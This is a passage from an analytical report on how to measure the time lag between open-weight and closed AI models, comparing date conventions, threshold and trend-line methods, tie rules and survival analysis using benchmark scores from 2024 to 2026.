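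A closed model has also occasionally led in China. Alibaba released Qwen 3.6 Plus on 31 March 2026, only through an API, and it scored 149.1, against 148.2 for the open-weight Kimi K2.5. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 retook the lead on 20 April with a score of 151.6. Between those dates, an analyst who used only open-weight models would have slightly underestimated China's best score.

Raschka's December lags for the two countries' leading open-weight models come from these scores on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index:

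| Open-weight model | Country | Score | First closed model to reach it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 337 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo | United States | 323 | Claude Fable 5 | 177 days |

Raschka concludes that the two leaders are about three months apart, because closed models took that long to get from Ergo's score (323) to Kimi's (337). Comparing the two models' release dates gives a different answer. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November and those of Ergo on 1 December, so at Ergo's score the American side was at least 27 days behind (own calculation, from the figures of 3 December 2026), and further behind if an earlier Chinese open-weight model had already reached 323. At Kimi's score, the lag was 29 days on 3 December and still growing, because no American open-weight model had reached 337.

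The relevant lag is 93 days for someone who wants the best downloadable model regardless of origin, and 177 days for a US agency that may use only American models. Neither figure reliably measures the effect of export limits on Chinese AI. If OpenAI published the weights of GPT-6 Astra, the open-weight lag would shrink immediately, but Chinese developers would be as far behind as before.

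## Announcement dates and public-availability dates

After choosing a closed model, an analyst has to choose which of its dates to count from. OpenAI first showed results from its reasoning model o3 on 20 December 2024 and released the model 117 days later, on 16 April 2025. The first open-weight model to score above o3 in Epoch AI's May 2026 table was Kimi K2.5, released on 27 January 2026. Open-weight models therefore took 403 days to pass o3 counting from the announcement, or 286 days counting from the release (own calculations from that table).

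### The dates of one model

Most models have several dates that someone could reasonably call the release date:

| Event | Example | What it tells an analyst |
|---|---|---|
| The developer first shows results | o3, 20 December 2024 | what the laboratory could do |
| A preview opens to users | DeepSeek's R1-Lite-Preview, 20 November 2024 | what users could try |
| The model appears in an app | o1, 5 December 2024 | what a person could use |
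| The model appears in an API | o1, 17 December 2024 | what a company could build on |
| The developer posts the weights | Kimi K3, 27 July 2026 | what anyone could download |
| A new version appears under the old name | DeepSeek's R1, 28 May 2025 | when users got the new version's abilities |

Some models are available before their developers acknowledge them. Z.ai first offered GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller relative of GLM-5.3, anonymously as Ox Alpha. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, it became popular with users before the company confirmed that the model was its own.

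The app and API dates are often close together, but Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 3 as published on 17 February 2025 and the API version it scored as released on 9 April. This 51-day gap doesn't affect any lag on Epoch AI's index, because Grok 3 scored 139.2 and o1 had already reached 142.8. An analyst can save some work by checking dates carefully only for models that set a record.

Even a correct date may not mean that everyone could use the model. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reported that Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026 and stopped accepting new subscriptions three days later because it had run out of computing capacity. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the size of the download as 1.56 terabytes, so most users still depend on a company that hosts the model, even with the weights posted.

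### Two dates for o3

No open-weight model released before Kimi K2.5 scores above o3 in the May 2026 table. DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, came closest, with a score of 146.5 to o3's 147.3. The table has no score for the DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale variant, released on the same day. If that variant would score above o3, both lags would be 57 days shorter.

The choice of date also changes the lag for open-weight models that scored slightly below o3. If the December date is right, o3 was the first closed model to reach every score between o1's 142.8 and its 147.3. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B Thinking, released on 25 July 2025 with a score of 145.8, was 217 days behind counting from December and 100 days behind counting from April. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the lags are 346 and 229 days (own calculations, from the May 2026 table).

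The December date is doubtful because the model OpenAI showed in December was not the one it released in April. The released model scored much lower on ARC Prize's puzzles. However, the preview had been trained on puzzles of that kind, so the difference may be smaller on other tests.

Epoch AI's score of 147.3 is for the April version, and its table has no separate row for the preview. The 403-day figure therefore combines the preview's December date with the April version's score. It is a fair measure of how far ahead OpenAI was if the preview would have scored at least 147.3; otherwise, the count should start later. I don't see a way to determine this from the published scores. The 286-day figure is safer because its date and score are for the same version.

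Two dates from the same column of a table can still mark different kinds of events. Epoch AI's publication column lists o3's announcement date, but for Kimi K2.5 it lists 2 February 2026, six days after the release. An analyst who relied on that column would get a lag of 409 days, measured from the first demonstration of o3 to a later publication about Kimi K2.5.

### Services that open before the weights are out

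Open-weight developers also show or sell models before anyone can download them. This has become common since the summer of 2026:

| Model | Launch | Weights posted | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June | 16 June | none |
| Kimi K3 | 17 July | 27 July | 10 days |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August | 25 August | 11 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | by 27 October | 4 November | at least 8 days |

The GLM-5.2 dates come from *GLM-5.2*, in which SemiAnalysis found that Z.ai created the download page on the day of the launch. Lv (2026) confirms in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* that Moonshot posted the Kimi K3 weights on 27 July, the date on the countdown in Hugging Face's *Upcoming release* (2026).

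TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026) reported that Z.ai would release the weights two weeks after the launch, once it had done more safety testing. noze's *GLM-5.3* found that they arrived on 25 August, three days early. An analyst who had recorded the promised date would need to correct it.

Raschka dates a model from the day its weights became public, which gives Kimi K3 a lag of 95 days. Dating it from the launch of its service gives 85 days. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out, but at most 56 days behind when customers could first use it, since Artificial Analysis had tested it by 27 October (own calculations, from Raschka's figures of 3 December 2026).

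A delay of about ten days is small next to the 117 days for o3, but it can produce a false trend. GLM-5.2 had no delay and the three later models did, so a chart based on weights-release dates would show the lag growing by about ten days even if the gap between the laboratories had not changed.

The launch of the service is the better date for buyers, who can pay to use the model from then on. People worried about misuse are better served by the date the weights are released, because the developer then loses control over who uses the model. AISI therefore waited for Kimi K3's weights before comparing it with closed models on the same basis as GLM-5.2.

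Commentators often call a model open-weight as soon as its developer promises to publish the weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* described GLM-5.3 as effectively tied with the open-weight leader, Kimi K3, while GLM-5.3's weights were still pending. Three days after Kimi K3's launch, Alibaba introduced Qwen3.8-Max-Preview and, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, promised to release that model's weights too. Developers can delay or abandon these releases, so an analyst should add a model to the open-weight frontier only once its weights can be downloaded.

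The posted weights may also differ from the service that testers used at launch. Z.ai's model card for the downloadable version, *GLM-5.3*, lists 54.4% on the hacking test ExploitBench, the same score the company reported at launch. One of its other scores is dated 14 August, before the weights were out. The card is therefore weak evidence that the download performs as well as the service. The two are most likely the same model, but a tester would have to run the weights to confirm this.

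DeepSeek's first reasoning model had a much longer delay. On 20 November 2024, 69 days after o1-preview's release, the company put R1-Lite-Preview in its chat app and reported that it matched o1-preview in competition mathematics. It released R1's weights 61 days later, which gives the 130 days in Raschka's count. The 69-day figure gives some indication of how quickly DeepSeek learned to build a reasoning model, but it doesn't measure when people could download one. It also has the same weakness as the December date for o3, because R1-Lite-Preview and R1 were different models.

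### New versions under old names

DeepSeek updated R1 on 28 May 2025 and kept the name. Epoch AI's October 2025 table lists the updated version with a publication date of 20 January 2025, the day the original R1 came out, which is 128 days too early for the new version's score. The same row has the correct date in the column for version releases, so the error affects only those who use the publication date.

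The updated R1 scored 139.6 in the October 2025 table, and the first closed model to reach that level was o1, at 140.6. The lag from o1's API release to the true date of the R1 update is 162 days, but using the January date reduces it to 34 days (own calculations from that table).

The same table contains a similar error for a closed model. It lists the June 2025 version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 146.1, under a publication date of 25 March. The closed frontier therefore appears to reach 146.1 at least 72 days before Google released that version. This makes the lag too long for an open-weight model at that level, whereas the error for R1 makes it too short. The two errors do not cancel out because they apply at different scores.

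Epoch AI's May 2026 table gives both versions their own publication dates, but it still lists the September 2025 version of Kimi K2 under a date in July. It also dates one release too late, listing Alibaba's preview of its reasoning model QwQ-32B under 6 March 2025, 98 days after it came out on 28 November 2024. The preview has no score on Epoch AI's index, so the error doesn't affect the index, but it could affect estimates that combine the table's dates with scores from another test.

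Treating each version as a separate model, with its own date and score, avoids all of these errors. Developers usually include a date in the technical name, such as "DeepSeek-R1-0528" or "o3-2025-04-16". A score published only for "R1" or "GPT-4o" is hard to use because the tester may have run any of several versions released months apart.

### How mismatched dates bias the lag

The natural baseline is Raschka's, which runs from the day the public could first use the closed model to the day the open-weight developer posted the weights. Other combinations of dates move the result in a predictable direction:

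| Date for the closed model | Date for the open-weight model | Effect on the lag | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| first results | weights posted | longer | o3: 117 days |
| public access | announcement or service launch | shorter | Kimi K3: 10 days |
| original version's date, later version's score | weights posted | longer | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 72 days |
| public access | original version's date, later version's score | shorter | R1: 128 days |

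The examples are our own calculations from the dates above. In each row, the error equals the time between the date the analyst should have used and the date in the table, as long as the same closed model remains the first to reach the score. If another closed model reached it between those dates, the error is smaller.

People with an interest in the result can easily exploit the choice of dates without misstating any of them. An open-weight developer gets the shortest lag by counting from the day a closed model went on sale to its own launch-day announcement of scores. A closed developer gets the longest lag by counting from its own first demonstration to the day a rival's weights are released.

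The usual remedy is to date both models by the same kind of event. An analyst comparing laboratories would measure the time between the two models' first results, while one comparing what customers could buy would measure the time between the openings of their public services. Matching the events also removes some of the effect of companies' marketing habits, since some developers announce early whether their models are open or closed.

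A lag cannot always start and end with the same kind of event. Closed models have no weights release date, so a lag that ends when an open model's weights can be downloaded must start with something else. The best available starting point is the date the closed model became publicly accessible, because that is when people outside the company could first use a model of that quality.

A defender's preparation time also calls for different events. It starts when defenders first get access to a closed model, even if the public does not, and ends when attackers can download an equivalent. At GLM-5.3's score of 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, the lag depends on the dates as follows:

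| From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's release | GLM-5.3's launch | 113 |
| GPT-5.5's release | GLM-5.3's weights | 124 |
| Mythos Preview's announcement | GLM-5.3's weights | 140 |
| GPT-5.5's release | date of the scores, 23 October | 183 |

These figures were calculated for this report from the scores of 23 October 2026. The third row is closest to the time that vetted defenders had, although many of them may have received Mythos Preview after the announcement.

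The last row, which matches the published lag of six to seven months, instead measures how old the best open-weight model's abilities were in October. The date of the estimate therefore added more to this lag than the choice between launch and weights-release dates, or between restricted-access and public-access dates.

Differences of a day or two are negligible. Epoch AI's May 2026 table gives both 5 and 6 April 2025 for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and both 28 and 29 April for one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, in different rows. Time zones alone can cause such differences when one developer is in Beijing and the other in San Francisco.

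## Counting when open-weight models reach earlier scores

After choosing the tests, models and dates, an analyst must convert the scores into a lag in months. The most direct way is the threshold method, which measures the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to reach a fixed score. It requires no assumption about how fast scores rise, but choices in how to apply it can change the result by months. For Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, two correct readings of the same table give lags of 5.0 and 8.4 months.

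### Choosing the score levels

The analyst chooses a set of score levels, finds the lag at each one and averages the results, as in the earlier example with invented models. The table below does this for the ECI, with a level every two points. The lags were calculated for this report from Epoch AI's May 2026 table. Where no open-weight model had reached a level by 28 May, the lag is counted up to that date.

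| ECI level | First closed model | First open-weight model | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 136 | o1-mini, 12 September 2024 | DeepSeek R1, 20 January 2025 | 130 |
| 138 | o1, 17 December 2024 | DeepSeek R1, 20 January 2025 | 34 |
| 140 | o1, 17 December 2024 | updated R1, 28 May 2025 | 162 |
| 142 | o1, 17 December 2024 | updated R1, 28 May 2025 | 162 |
| 144 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 25 March 2025 | Qwen3-235B Thinking, 25 July 2025 | 122 |
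| 146 | o3, 16 April 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2, 1 December 2025 | 229 |
| 148 | o3-pro, 10 June 2025 | Kimi K2.5, 27 January 2026 | 231 |
| 150 | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | Kimi K2.6, 20 April 2026 | 256 |
| 152 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | none yet | at least 191 |
| 154 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 11 December 2025 | none yet | at least 168 |
| 156 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 19 February 2026 | none yet | at least 98 |
| 158 | GPT-5.5, 23 April 2026 | none yet | at least 35 |

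The eight completed lags average 166 days, or 5.4 months. Moving every level up by one point, to 137, 139 and so on, lowers the average to 4.8 months. Averaging over every score from 136 to 151.6, the highest open-weight score, avoids this arbitrary choice of levels and gives 5.0 months.

The range of scores affects the average lag more than the spacing does. The original R1 came out 34 days after o1, and that short lag applies to more than three points of the scale. If the range starts just above R1's score of 139.9, the average lag rises to 6.1 months (own calculations from the same table).

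The spacing between score levels also matters when an analyst combines several benchmarks. Closer levels can produce more data points, which gives a benchmark more influence on the overall trend. On ARC-AGI-2, the WeirdML team set the levels closer together than the usual five percentage points because several models had similar scores there. The team counts each pair of models only once, which limits the extra influence.

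### Two lags for Kimi K2.6

Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on the ECI. GPT-5 had come out 256 days earlier and scored 150.0, so it took 8.4 months for an open-weight model to match it. Because Kimi K2.6 scored higher than GPT-5, the lag can also be measured from Gemini 3 Pro, the first closed model to score above 151.6. Gemini 3 Pro came out 153 days before Kimi K2.6, which gives a lag of 5.0 months.

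GPT-5 Pro was the only closed model to set a record between those two. It was released on 7 October 2025 and scored 150.2, and counting from its release gives a lag of 195 days, or 6.4 months. GPT-5.1 came out five days before Gemini 3 Pro but scored slightly below GPT-5.

The two main figures describe different performance levels, 150.0 and 151.6. The 5.0-month figure is the lag at Kimi K2.6's own score and is the shortest lag that the model ended. A developer who wants to look close to the frontier would choose it, while a competitor could choose the comparison with GPT-5.

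A fairer summary would average the lag over all the scores that Kimi K2.6 added to the open-weight frontier, from Kimi K2.5's 148.2 up to 151.6. That average is 210 days, or 6.9 months, but it depends on which other open-weight models are in the comparison. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 scored 149.94 on 7 April 2026, though Epoch AI's table leaves its accessibility blank. If GLM-5.1 counts as open-weight, it had already ended most of the long lag behind GPT-5, and the average for Kimi K2.6 falls to 5.3 months. The average over the whole range from 148.2 to 151.6 falls by only a week (own calculations, from the May 2026 table). Averages over a fixed range of scores are therefore more stable than averages for individual models.

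### Epoch AI's two procedures

For its October 2025 estimate, Epoch AI used a method similar to the threshold method with very finely spaced levels. It drew the two frontiers from January 2023 to October 2025 and averaged the horizontal distance between them over all the scores both had reached. The average lag was 3.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. In its headline, Epoch AI described the lag as around three months.

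In May 2026, Epoch AI calculated the lag for each day from 1 January to 28 May, rather than for each score. For each day, it took the open-weight model with the highest ECI and found the latest earlier date on which the best model available was not significantly better. The lag was the time since that date, and it averaged four months over the 148 days.

These averages weight the same releases differently. The October procedure counts every point on the scale equally, so a model that raises the open-weight frontier by many points has a large influence, as R1 did when it raised the frontier by almost seven. The May procedure counts every day equally, so models that lead for longer have more influence. Kimi K2.5 led for 83 of the 148 days, although it had raised the frontier by less than two points.

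The increase from 3.5 to four months is weak evidence that open-weight models were falling further behind, because it is small compared with the October interval and the two estimates cover different periods.

Missing scores can have a larger effect. In October 2025, Epoch AI warned that the most recent lag probably looked too long, because it had too few results to score new open-weight models such as gpt-oss-120b and MiniMax-M2. The warning was right, but the more important omission was Qwen3-235B Thinking, which had come out in July 2025 and later received a score of 145.8. By May 2026, gpt-oss-120b had a score of 140.8, below the updated R1's 142.2, so including it would not have shortened the lag. Counting Qwen3-235B Thinking instead of the updated R1 as the best open-weight model shortens the lag on 30 October 2025 by about four months, from 317 days to 197 (own calculations, from the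 May 2026 table).

### When a slightly lower score counts

Both of Epoch AI's procedures have a tie rule that can count an open-weight model as caught up with a closed model that scored higher. In October, for example, Epoch AI counted DeepSeek-V2 as having caught up with GPT-4 after about 14 months, although DeepSeek-V2 scored 125 and GPT-4 scored 126.

The May 2026 version of the rule uses a statistical method called the bootstrap. Epoch AI drew many random samples from its benchmark results, allowing the same result to come up more than once in a sample, and recalculated every model's ECI from each sample. An open-weight model counted as having caught up if it scored higher than the closed model in at least 5% of the samples. When Epoch AI instead required a higher score in the original data, the average lag rose from four months to six.

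The two scores in each comparison need to come from the same sample. Some errors move both scores in the same direction, because the whole scale shifts or stretches when the results change, and comparing scores within one sample removes much of this shared error. An analyst who has only the published ranges cannot do this, and so cannot apply Epoch AI's rule correctly. For example, Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.6 a range of 148.4 to 159.3 and GPT-5.4 a range of 153.4 to 164.0. If the errors in the two scores were independent, Kimi K2.6 would score higher in more than 10% of the comparisons, so it would count as level with a model released only 46 days earlier (own calculation from the May 2026 table, assuming roughly normal errors).

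The main argument for a tie rule is that small score differences mean very little. GLM-5.1 scored 0.06 points below GPT-5, but the uncertainty in each score spans about ten points. If only a higher score counts, GLM-5.1 did not reach GPT-5's level, and the lag continued until another model scored higher. Kimi K2.6 did so 13 days later, but it could have taken months.

The estimated lag for Llama 3.1 405B depends on which rule is used. According to Epoch AI's October analysis, this open-weight model was on par with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model until o1-mini came out in September 2024. By the tie rule, there was no lag during the seven weeks between the releases of Llama and o1-mini. But in the May 2026 table, Llama scored about one point lower than Claude. If only an equal or higher score counts, the lag was 33 days when Llama was released and 83 days on the day before o1-mini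 came out (own calculations).

The argument against the rule is that it shortens the lag whenever the evidence is poor. A closed model can win 94% of the comparisons and still count as tied. Open-weight models with fewer benchmark results tend to have wider ranges, which makes it easier for them to tie with much better models. DeepSeek-V3.1, for instance, scored 138.9, but its range went up to 150.7, above GPT-5's score. DeepSeek-V3.1 never led the open-weight frontier, so it did not affect the estimate, but a leading model with as few results could.

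The rule is also one-sided. An equally strict rule in the other direction would require the open-weight model to win at least 95% of the comparisons, and would give an average lag longer than six months. Six months is therefore the better single estimate from this data, while four months is closer to the shortest lag that the results do not rule out. A defender who wants to know when attackers might already have an equivalent model has good reason to use four months, but even six months may be too optimistic for a company deciding whether it can replace a closed model without losing quality.

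### Looking forward and looking back

A completed lag has a start date and an end date, and an analyst plotting a trend has to assign the lag to one of them. For example, DeepSeek R1 reached several of o1-preview's scores after 4.3 months. The WeirdML team calls this a forward-looking lag if it is plotted at September 2024, when o1-preview came out, and a backward-looking lag if it is plotted at January 2025, when R1 came out.

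Most people care about the forward-looking lag, which is how long open-weight models will take to match today's best closed models. Nobody can calculate it yet, because open-weight models have not matched those models. The backward-looking lag is how long ago closed models first reached today's best open-weight performance, and analysts can calculate it immediately.

The WeirdML team chose the backward-looking version, which produces some surprising data points. A reader of the study asked how Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, could be ten months behind on ARC-AGI-2 when Grok 4, a closed model from July 2025, had outscored it. At Kimi K2.5's own score, the lag was presumably closer to six and a half months. The team replied that Kimi K2.5 was also the first open-weight model to reach a lower score, which a closed model had reached about ten months earlier. The ten-month figure is the lag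 at that lower score.

Levels that no open-weight model has reached cause the most trouble for forward-looking trends. In the ECI table above, closed models reached four levels between November 2025 and April 2026 that open-weight models had not reached by 28 May. If an analyst drops these levels, the only recent lags left in the data are short ones, so the lag appears to shrink towards the present even if open-weight models are catching up at the same speed as before.

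Treating the minimum lags as final is no better. Including 191, 168, 98 and 35 days lowers the average from 166 days to 152, because the newest levels have had little time to build up a long lag.

Medical researchers face the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, and the standard solution is survival analysis. A patient who is still alive after 191 days, when the study ends, counts as evidence about those 191 days and then leaves the calculation. This method gives an average lag of 183 days, or 6.0 months, across the twelve ECI levels, about half a month more than the average of the completed lags alone (own calculation, Kaplan–Meier method, from the May 2026 table). The figure is rough because there are only twelve levels and one new model can end the lag at several of them at once. It also assumes that the unfinished lags will end in the same way as the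 completed ones.

A backward-looking trend avoids this bias. It records each lag on the date a new open-weight model reaches the earlier level, whether the lag was long or short. The WeirdML team can therefore compare recent lags fairly with earlier ones. However, a very long lead doesn't affect the trend until it ends. If open-weight developers stopped releasing models, the trend would stop too, and it wouldn't show that the lag was growing.

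### Lucky scores

Lucky scores can give a large advantage to the side with more tested models. Suppose six models would each average 58% on a benchmark over many runs, but a single run typically differs from this average by about three points. Each model then has a 25% chance of scoring 60% or more in a single run. If five of the models are closed and one is open-weight, the chance that at least one closed model reaches 60% is 77% (own calculation, assuming normally distributed errors). The closed side will usually get the earlier date, even though all six models are equally good.

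Testing one model in several ways has a similar effect. Epoch AI's May 2026 table has rows for GPT-5 at minimal, low, medium and high effort, but only one row for Kimi K2.6. The extra rows give GPT-5 more chances to set a record, although a low-effort result is less likely to set one than a high-effort result. Open-weight models can benefit too. The table lists results for DeepSeek-V3.2 from DeepSeek's own service and from two other hosting companies.

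An evaluator could reduce the problem by giving every model the same number of runs and averaging them instead of taking the best, but this would not correct for the difference in how many models each side has. *How far behind are open models?* suggests using the statistical model behind the ECI to estimate the size of the bias. Epoch AI's tie rule biases the result in the opposite direction, towards a shorter lag, but there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel out.

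### The lag at release and the lag today

Two of the most recent estimates count back from each open-weight model's own score. They differ in which models they include and in the date on which they stop counting.

On the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, Raschka found that several flagship models had been roughly two to six months behind when their weights came out:

| Open-weight model | Lag at release |
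|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 days |
| DeepSeek R1 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 days |

These five lags average 107 days, or 3.5 months. Without Amazon Ergo, the average is 90 days (own calculations, from the figures of 3 December 2026). Ergo came out four weeks after Kimi K3.1 Pro and scored 14 points lower, so it did not set an open-weight record and does not belong in an average for the open-weight frontier. Raschka had good reason to include it, because he was also comparing American and Chinese models.

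yaroslavvb's tracker of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index also counts back to the first closed model with an equal or higher score, but it includes only models that beat every earlier open-weight model. Its shortest lag, the 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro, runs from the release of Claude Sonnet 4.6.

An inflated score can distort this kind of tracker because later models have to beat it to be included. The index scored the small model Solar Mini above several stronger open-weight models of its time, including Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 2 70B, so yaroslavvb removed it by hand.

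This happened because the tracker applied the June 2026 version of the index to every model, including those from 2023. The tests in that version are so hard that old models score near the bottom, where small differences can change their order. The same problem may also affect the tracker's longest lag, 9.8 months, which comes from matching DeepSeek V3 with Claude 3 Opus. On the ECI, DeepSeek V3 scored six points higher than Claude 3 Opus, and the first closed models to reach DeepSeek V3's level were o1-preview and o1-mini, only 3.4 months earlier (own calculation, from the May 2026 table).

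Both trackers measure the lag on the day of release, when it is at its lowest. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag, for example, had grown from 64 days to 93 by 3 December, because no better open-weight model had appeared.

The lag can rise and fall sharply between open-weight releases. The weights of Kimi K3 came out 100 days before those of Kimi K3.1 Pro. If no open-weight model beat Kimi K3 in that time, the lag rose from 95 days to 195, averaging about 145, and then dropped to 64 when Kimi K3.1 Pro came out (own calculation, from the figures of 3 December 2026). Measurements taken only on release days would show a fall from 95 days to 64 and miss the rise in between.

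The same difference appears in the ECI data for early 2026. The table below counts from the first closed model with a higher score, without a tie rule:

| Best open-weight model | Days in the lead, 1 January to 28 May 2026 | Lag at release | Average lag while in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 26 | 229 days | 273 days |
| Kimi K2.5 | 83 | 173 days | 214 days |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39 | 153 days | 172 days |

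Weighted by days in the lead, the lag at release averages 5.8 months and the daily lag averages 7.0 months (own calculations from the May 2026 table). Epoch AI's figure without the tie rule was six months. The release dates in its table do not explain the difference, and Epoch AI may have used different dates or a slightly different set of models.

New closed models have no effect on either measure. When Claude Fable 5.2 raised the closed record on the Progress Index to 368, Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag stayed the same because it was still counted from the first closed model to reach 337. A closed model that scored 338 would also have left the lag unchanged, although open-weight developers would have had far fewer points to make up.

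## Measuring the shift between whole trend lines

The curve-shift method fits a line to the record-setting models in each group and measures the time gap between the two lines. CAISI used it to estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind, and Mozilla used it on a different kind of data to estimate a lag of 4.4 months. The threshold method dates each score by the first model to reach it, so if that model's release slips by a month, the estimated lag changes by a month. The same delay changes the curve-shift estimate less because each line is fitted to all the record-setting models in its group.

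In the simplest version, the analyst fits

score = a + b × time

to each frontier, where b is the number of points gained per month and a is the height of the line at the start. If both groups improve at the same rate,

lag = (a_closed − a_open) / b

If both lines rise by one point a month and the closed line is six points higher, the lag is six months on every date and at every score.

### Lines that are not parallel

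Real frontiers rarely rise at the same rate. Epoch AI fitted a line to the 13 models that had set an ECI record between o1-mini in September 2024 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, all of them closed, and found a rise of 14 points a year. Its analysis has no line for open-weight models. A line through the eleven open-weight records from DeepSeek R1 to Kimi K3, counting GLM-5.1 as open-weight, rises by only about 10 points a year (own fit, from Epoch AI's scores of 1 September 2026). The lag therefore depends on when the analyst reads it:

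| Date | Closed line | Open-weight line | Score gap | Lag looking back | Lag looking forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2025 | 148.6 | 143.1 | 5.5 | 4.6 months | 6.4 months |
| 1 January 2026 | 155.8 | 148.4 | 7.4 | 6.3 months | 8.6 months |
| 1 July 2026 | 162.8 | 153.5 | 9.3 | 7.9 months | 10.8 months |

The lag looking back is the score gap divided by the closed models' rate of improvement, and the lag looking forward is the same gap divided by the open-weight models' rate. The two lags are equal when the trend lines are parallel, but here they differ by almost three months in July 2026.

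The lag also changes with the score, from 5.2 months at a score of 145 to 7.7 months at 153. An analyst who publishes a single figure from lines like these has to give the date or score at which it applies.

### CAISI's eight months

For its May 2026 evaluation of V4 Pro, CAISI used 16 benchmarks to place 35 models on its capability scale. It then fitted one line to the American models and another to the Chinese ones by least squares, which minimizes the sum of squared distances from the scores. It concluded that the American frontier tends to lead the Chinese one by roughly eight months.

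Measuring the lag from the release of a single comparable model gives nearly the same answer. CAISI found V4 Pro similar to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released 8.5 months earlier. GPT-5.5 came out the day before V4 Pro and scored 460 points higher. If both models were on their countries' trend lines, an eight-month lag would mean that American models had been gaining about 58 points a month. V4 Pro's margin of error, 28 points either way, would then shift the lag by only about half a month (own calculations, from CAISI's table of 1 May 2026). The choice of tests probably adds much more uncertainty.

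The July report on GLM-5.2 describes the method in more detail. CAISI again used 35 models, with 15 benchmarks, and fitted separate trend lines for overall capability and for cybersecurity. It started the lines at o1, because frontier models began to support reasoning then, and included only models that set a record for their country.

CAISI drew a 95% Working–Hotelling band around each line to show where the whole line could plausibly run. A straight line that leaves the band at any point is rejected at the 95% level. The band assumes that progress is linear, so it can't be used to test whether a line with a bend would fit better. CAISI did not convert the band into a range of months.

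The July report also does not give a lag between the trend lines. The six-month lag usually quoted for GLM-5.2 comes from its match with GPT-5.2. A consistent comparison with the eight months for V4 Pro would therefore use V4 Pro's match with GPT-5, although this makes little difference here.

### Where the line starts

CAISI's choice to start at o1 matters because reasoning models changed the trend, though the date of the change is unclear. According to Epoch AI, the ECI frontier rose by 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and by 14 for reasoning models. An earlier Epoch AI analysis put the change in April 2024, several months before o1-preview, and estimated the rates at about 8 and 15 points. In METR's measurements, growth in the length of tasks models can complete sped up by 40% in October 2024.

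A line fitted across the break describes neither period accurately. Starting the closed line at GPT-4, in March 2023, gives a slope of 13.6 points a year but puts GPT-4 nine points below its actual score. Starting at Claude 3 Opus a year later gives 15.8. V4 Pro's lag stays between 8.8 and 9.4 months whether the line starts at GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus or o1, because the three lines are close together around V4 Pro's score (own fits, from the scores of 1 September 2026).

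The open-weight line is more sensitive. The table keeps Epoch AI's closed line and changes only which open-weight records go into the other one:

| Open-weight records | Points per year | Lag on 1 July 2025 | Lag on 1 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From DeepSeek R1 | 10.4 | 4.6 months | 7.9 months |
| From DeepSeek R1, without Kimi K3 | 9.1 | 4.5 months | 8.8 months |
| From Llama 3.1 405B | 12.9 | 5.9 months | 7.0 months |

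These estimates also come from this report's own fits to the same scores. Starting the open-weight trend line at Llama 3.1 405B, released only six months before R1, instead of at R1 cuts the growth in the lag from more than three months to about one. DeepSeek V3 scored 133.1 in December 2024, and R1 scored 139.7 less than four weeks later. A line that starts before this jump includes it in the slope, which overstates how fast open-weight models have improved since.

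CAISI's rule avoids that problem but leaves fewer records to fit. With eleven records, one model can change the estimate a lot. Leaving out Kimi K3 adds almost a month to the estimated lag in July 2026.

### Task lengths that double

Some measures grow exponentially, so a straight line fits only their logarithms. One such measure is METR's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled person when a model has a 50% chance of completing it. Mozilla fitted trends to METR's data in September 2026 and estimated a lag of 4.4 months. It found that the time horizon doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open-weight models.

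Mozilla says the lag implies that closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long. The calculation also works in the other direction:

lag = log₂(1.74) × 5.5 = 0.80 × 5.5 = 4.4 months

The logarithm converts the ratio into 0.80 doublings. Closed models take 5.5 months per doubling, so the lag looking back is 0.80 × 5.5, or about 4.4 months, which is how long ago closed models were at the current open-weight level. Open-weight models take 3.9 months per doubling, so they would need 0.80 × 3.9, or about 3.1 months, to reach the current closed level. Both figures are correct, and an advocate for either side could choose the more favorable one.

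Here the open-weight line is steeper, the opposite of the result on the ECI. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 10.7 months, in July 2027 (own calculation, from the figures of 1 September 2026). I would put little weight on that date, because Mozilla calls its fit a simplified reproduction, and METR has tested so few of the leading open-weight models that one or two results could change the 3.9-month doubling time substantially. Dborin's line for the Artificial Analysis index also reached zero on a precise date, but open-weight models were still behind on that date.

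The doubling time for closed models is also uncertain. scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, puts the doubling time for software tasks at about four months. With Mozilla's ratio of 1.74, that would make the lag 3.2 months instead of 4.4.

Mozilla supports open models, and its chief technology officer described the report as partly advocacy, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla's choice of doubling time does not show this bias, since it published the longer of the two lags.

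### An interval and a trend for Kimi K3

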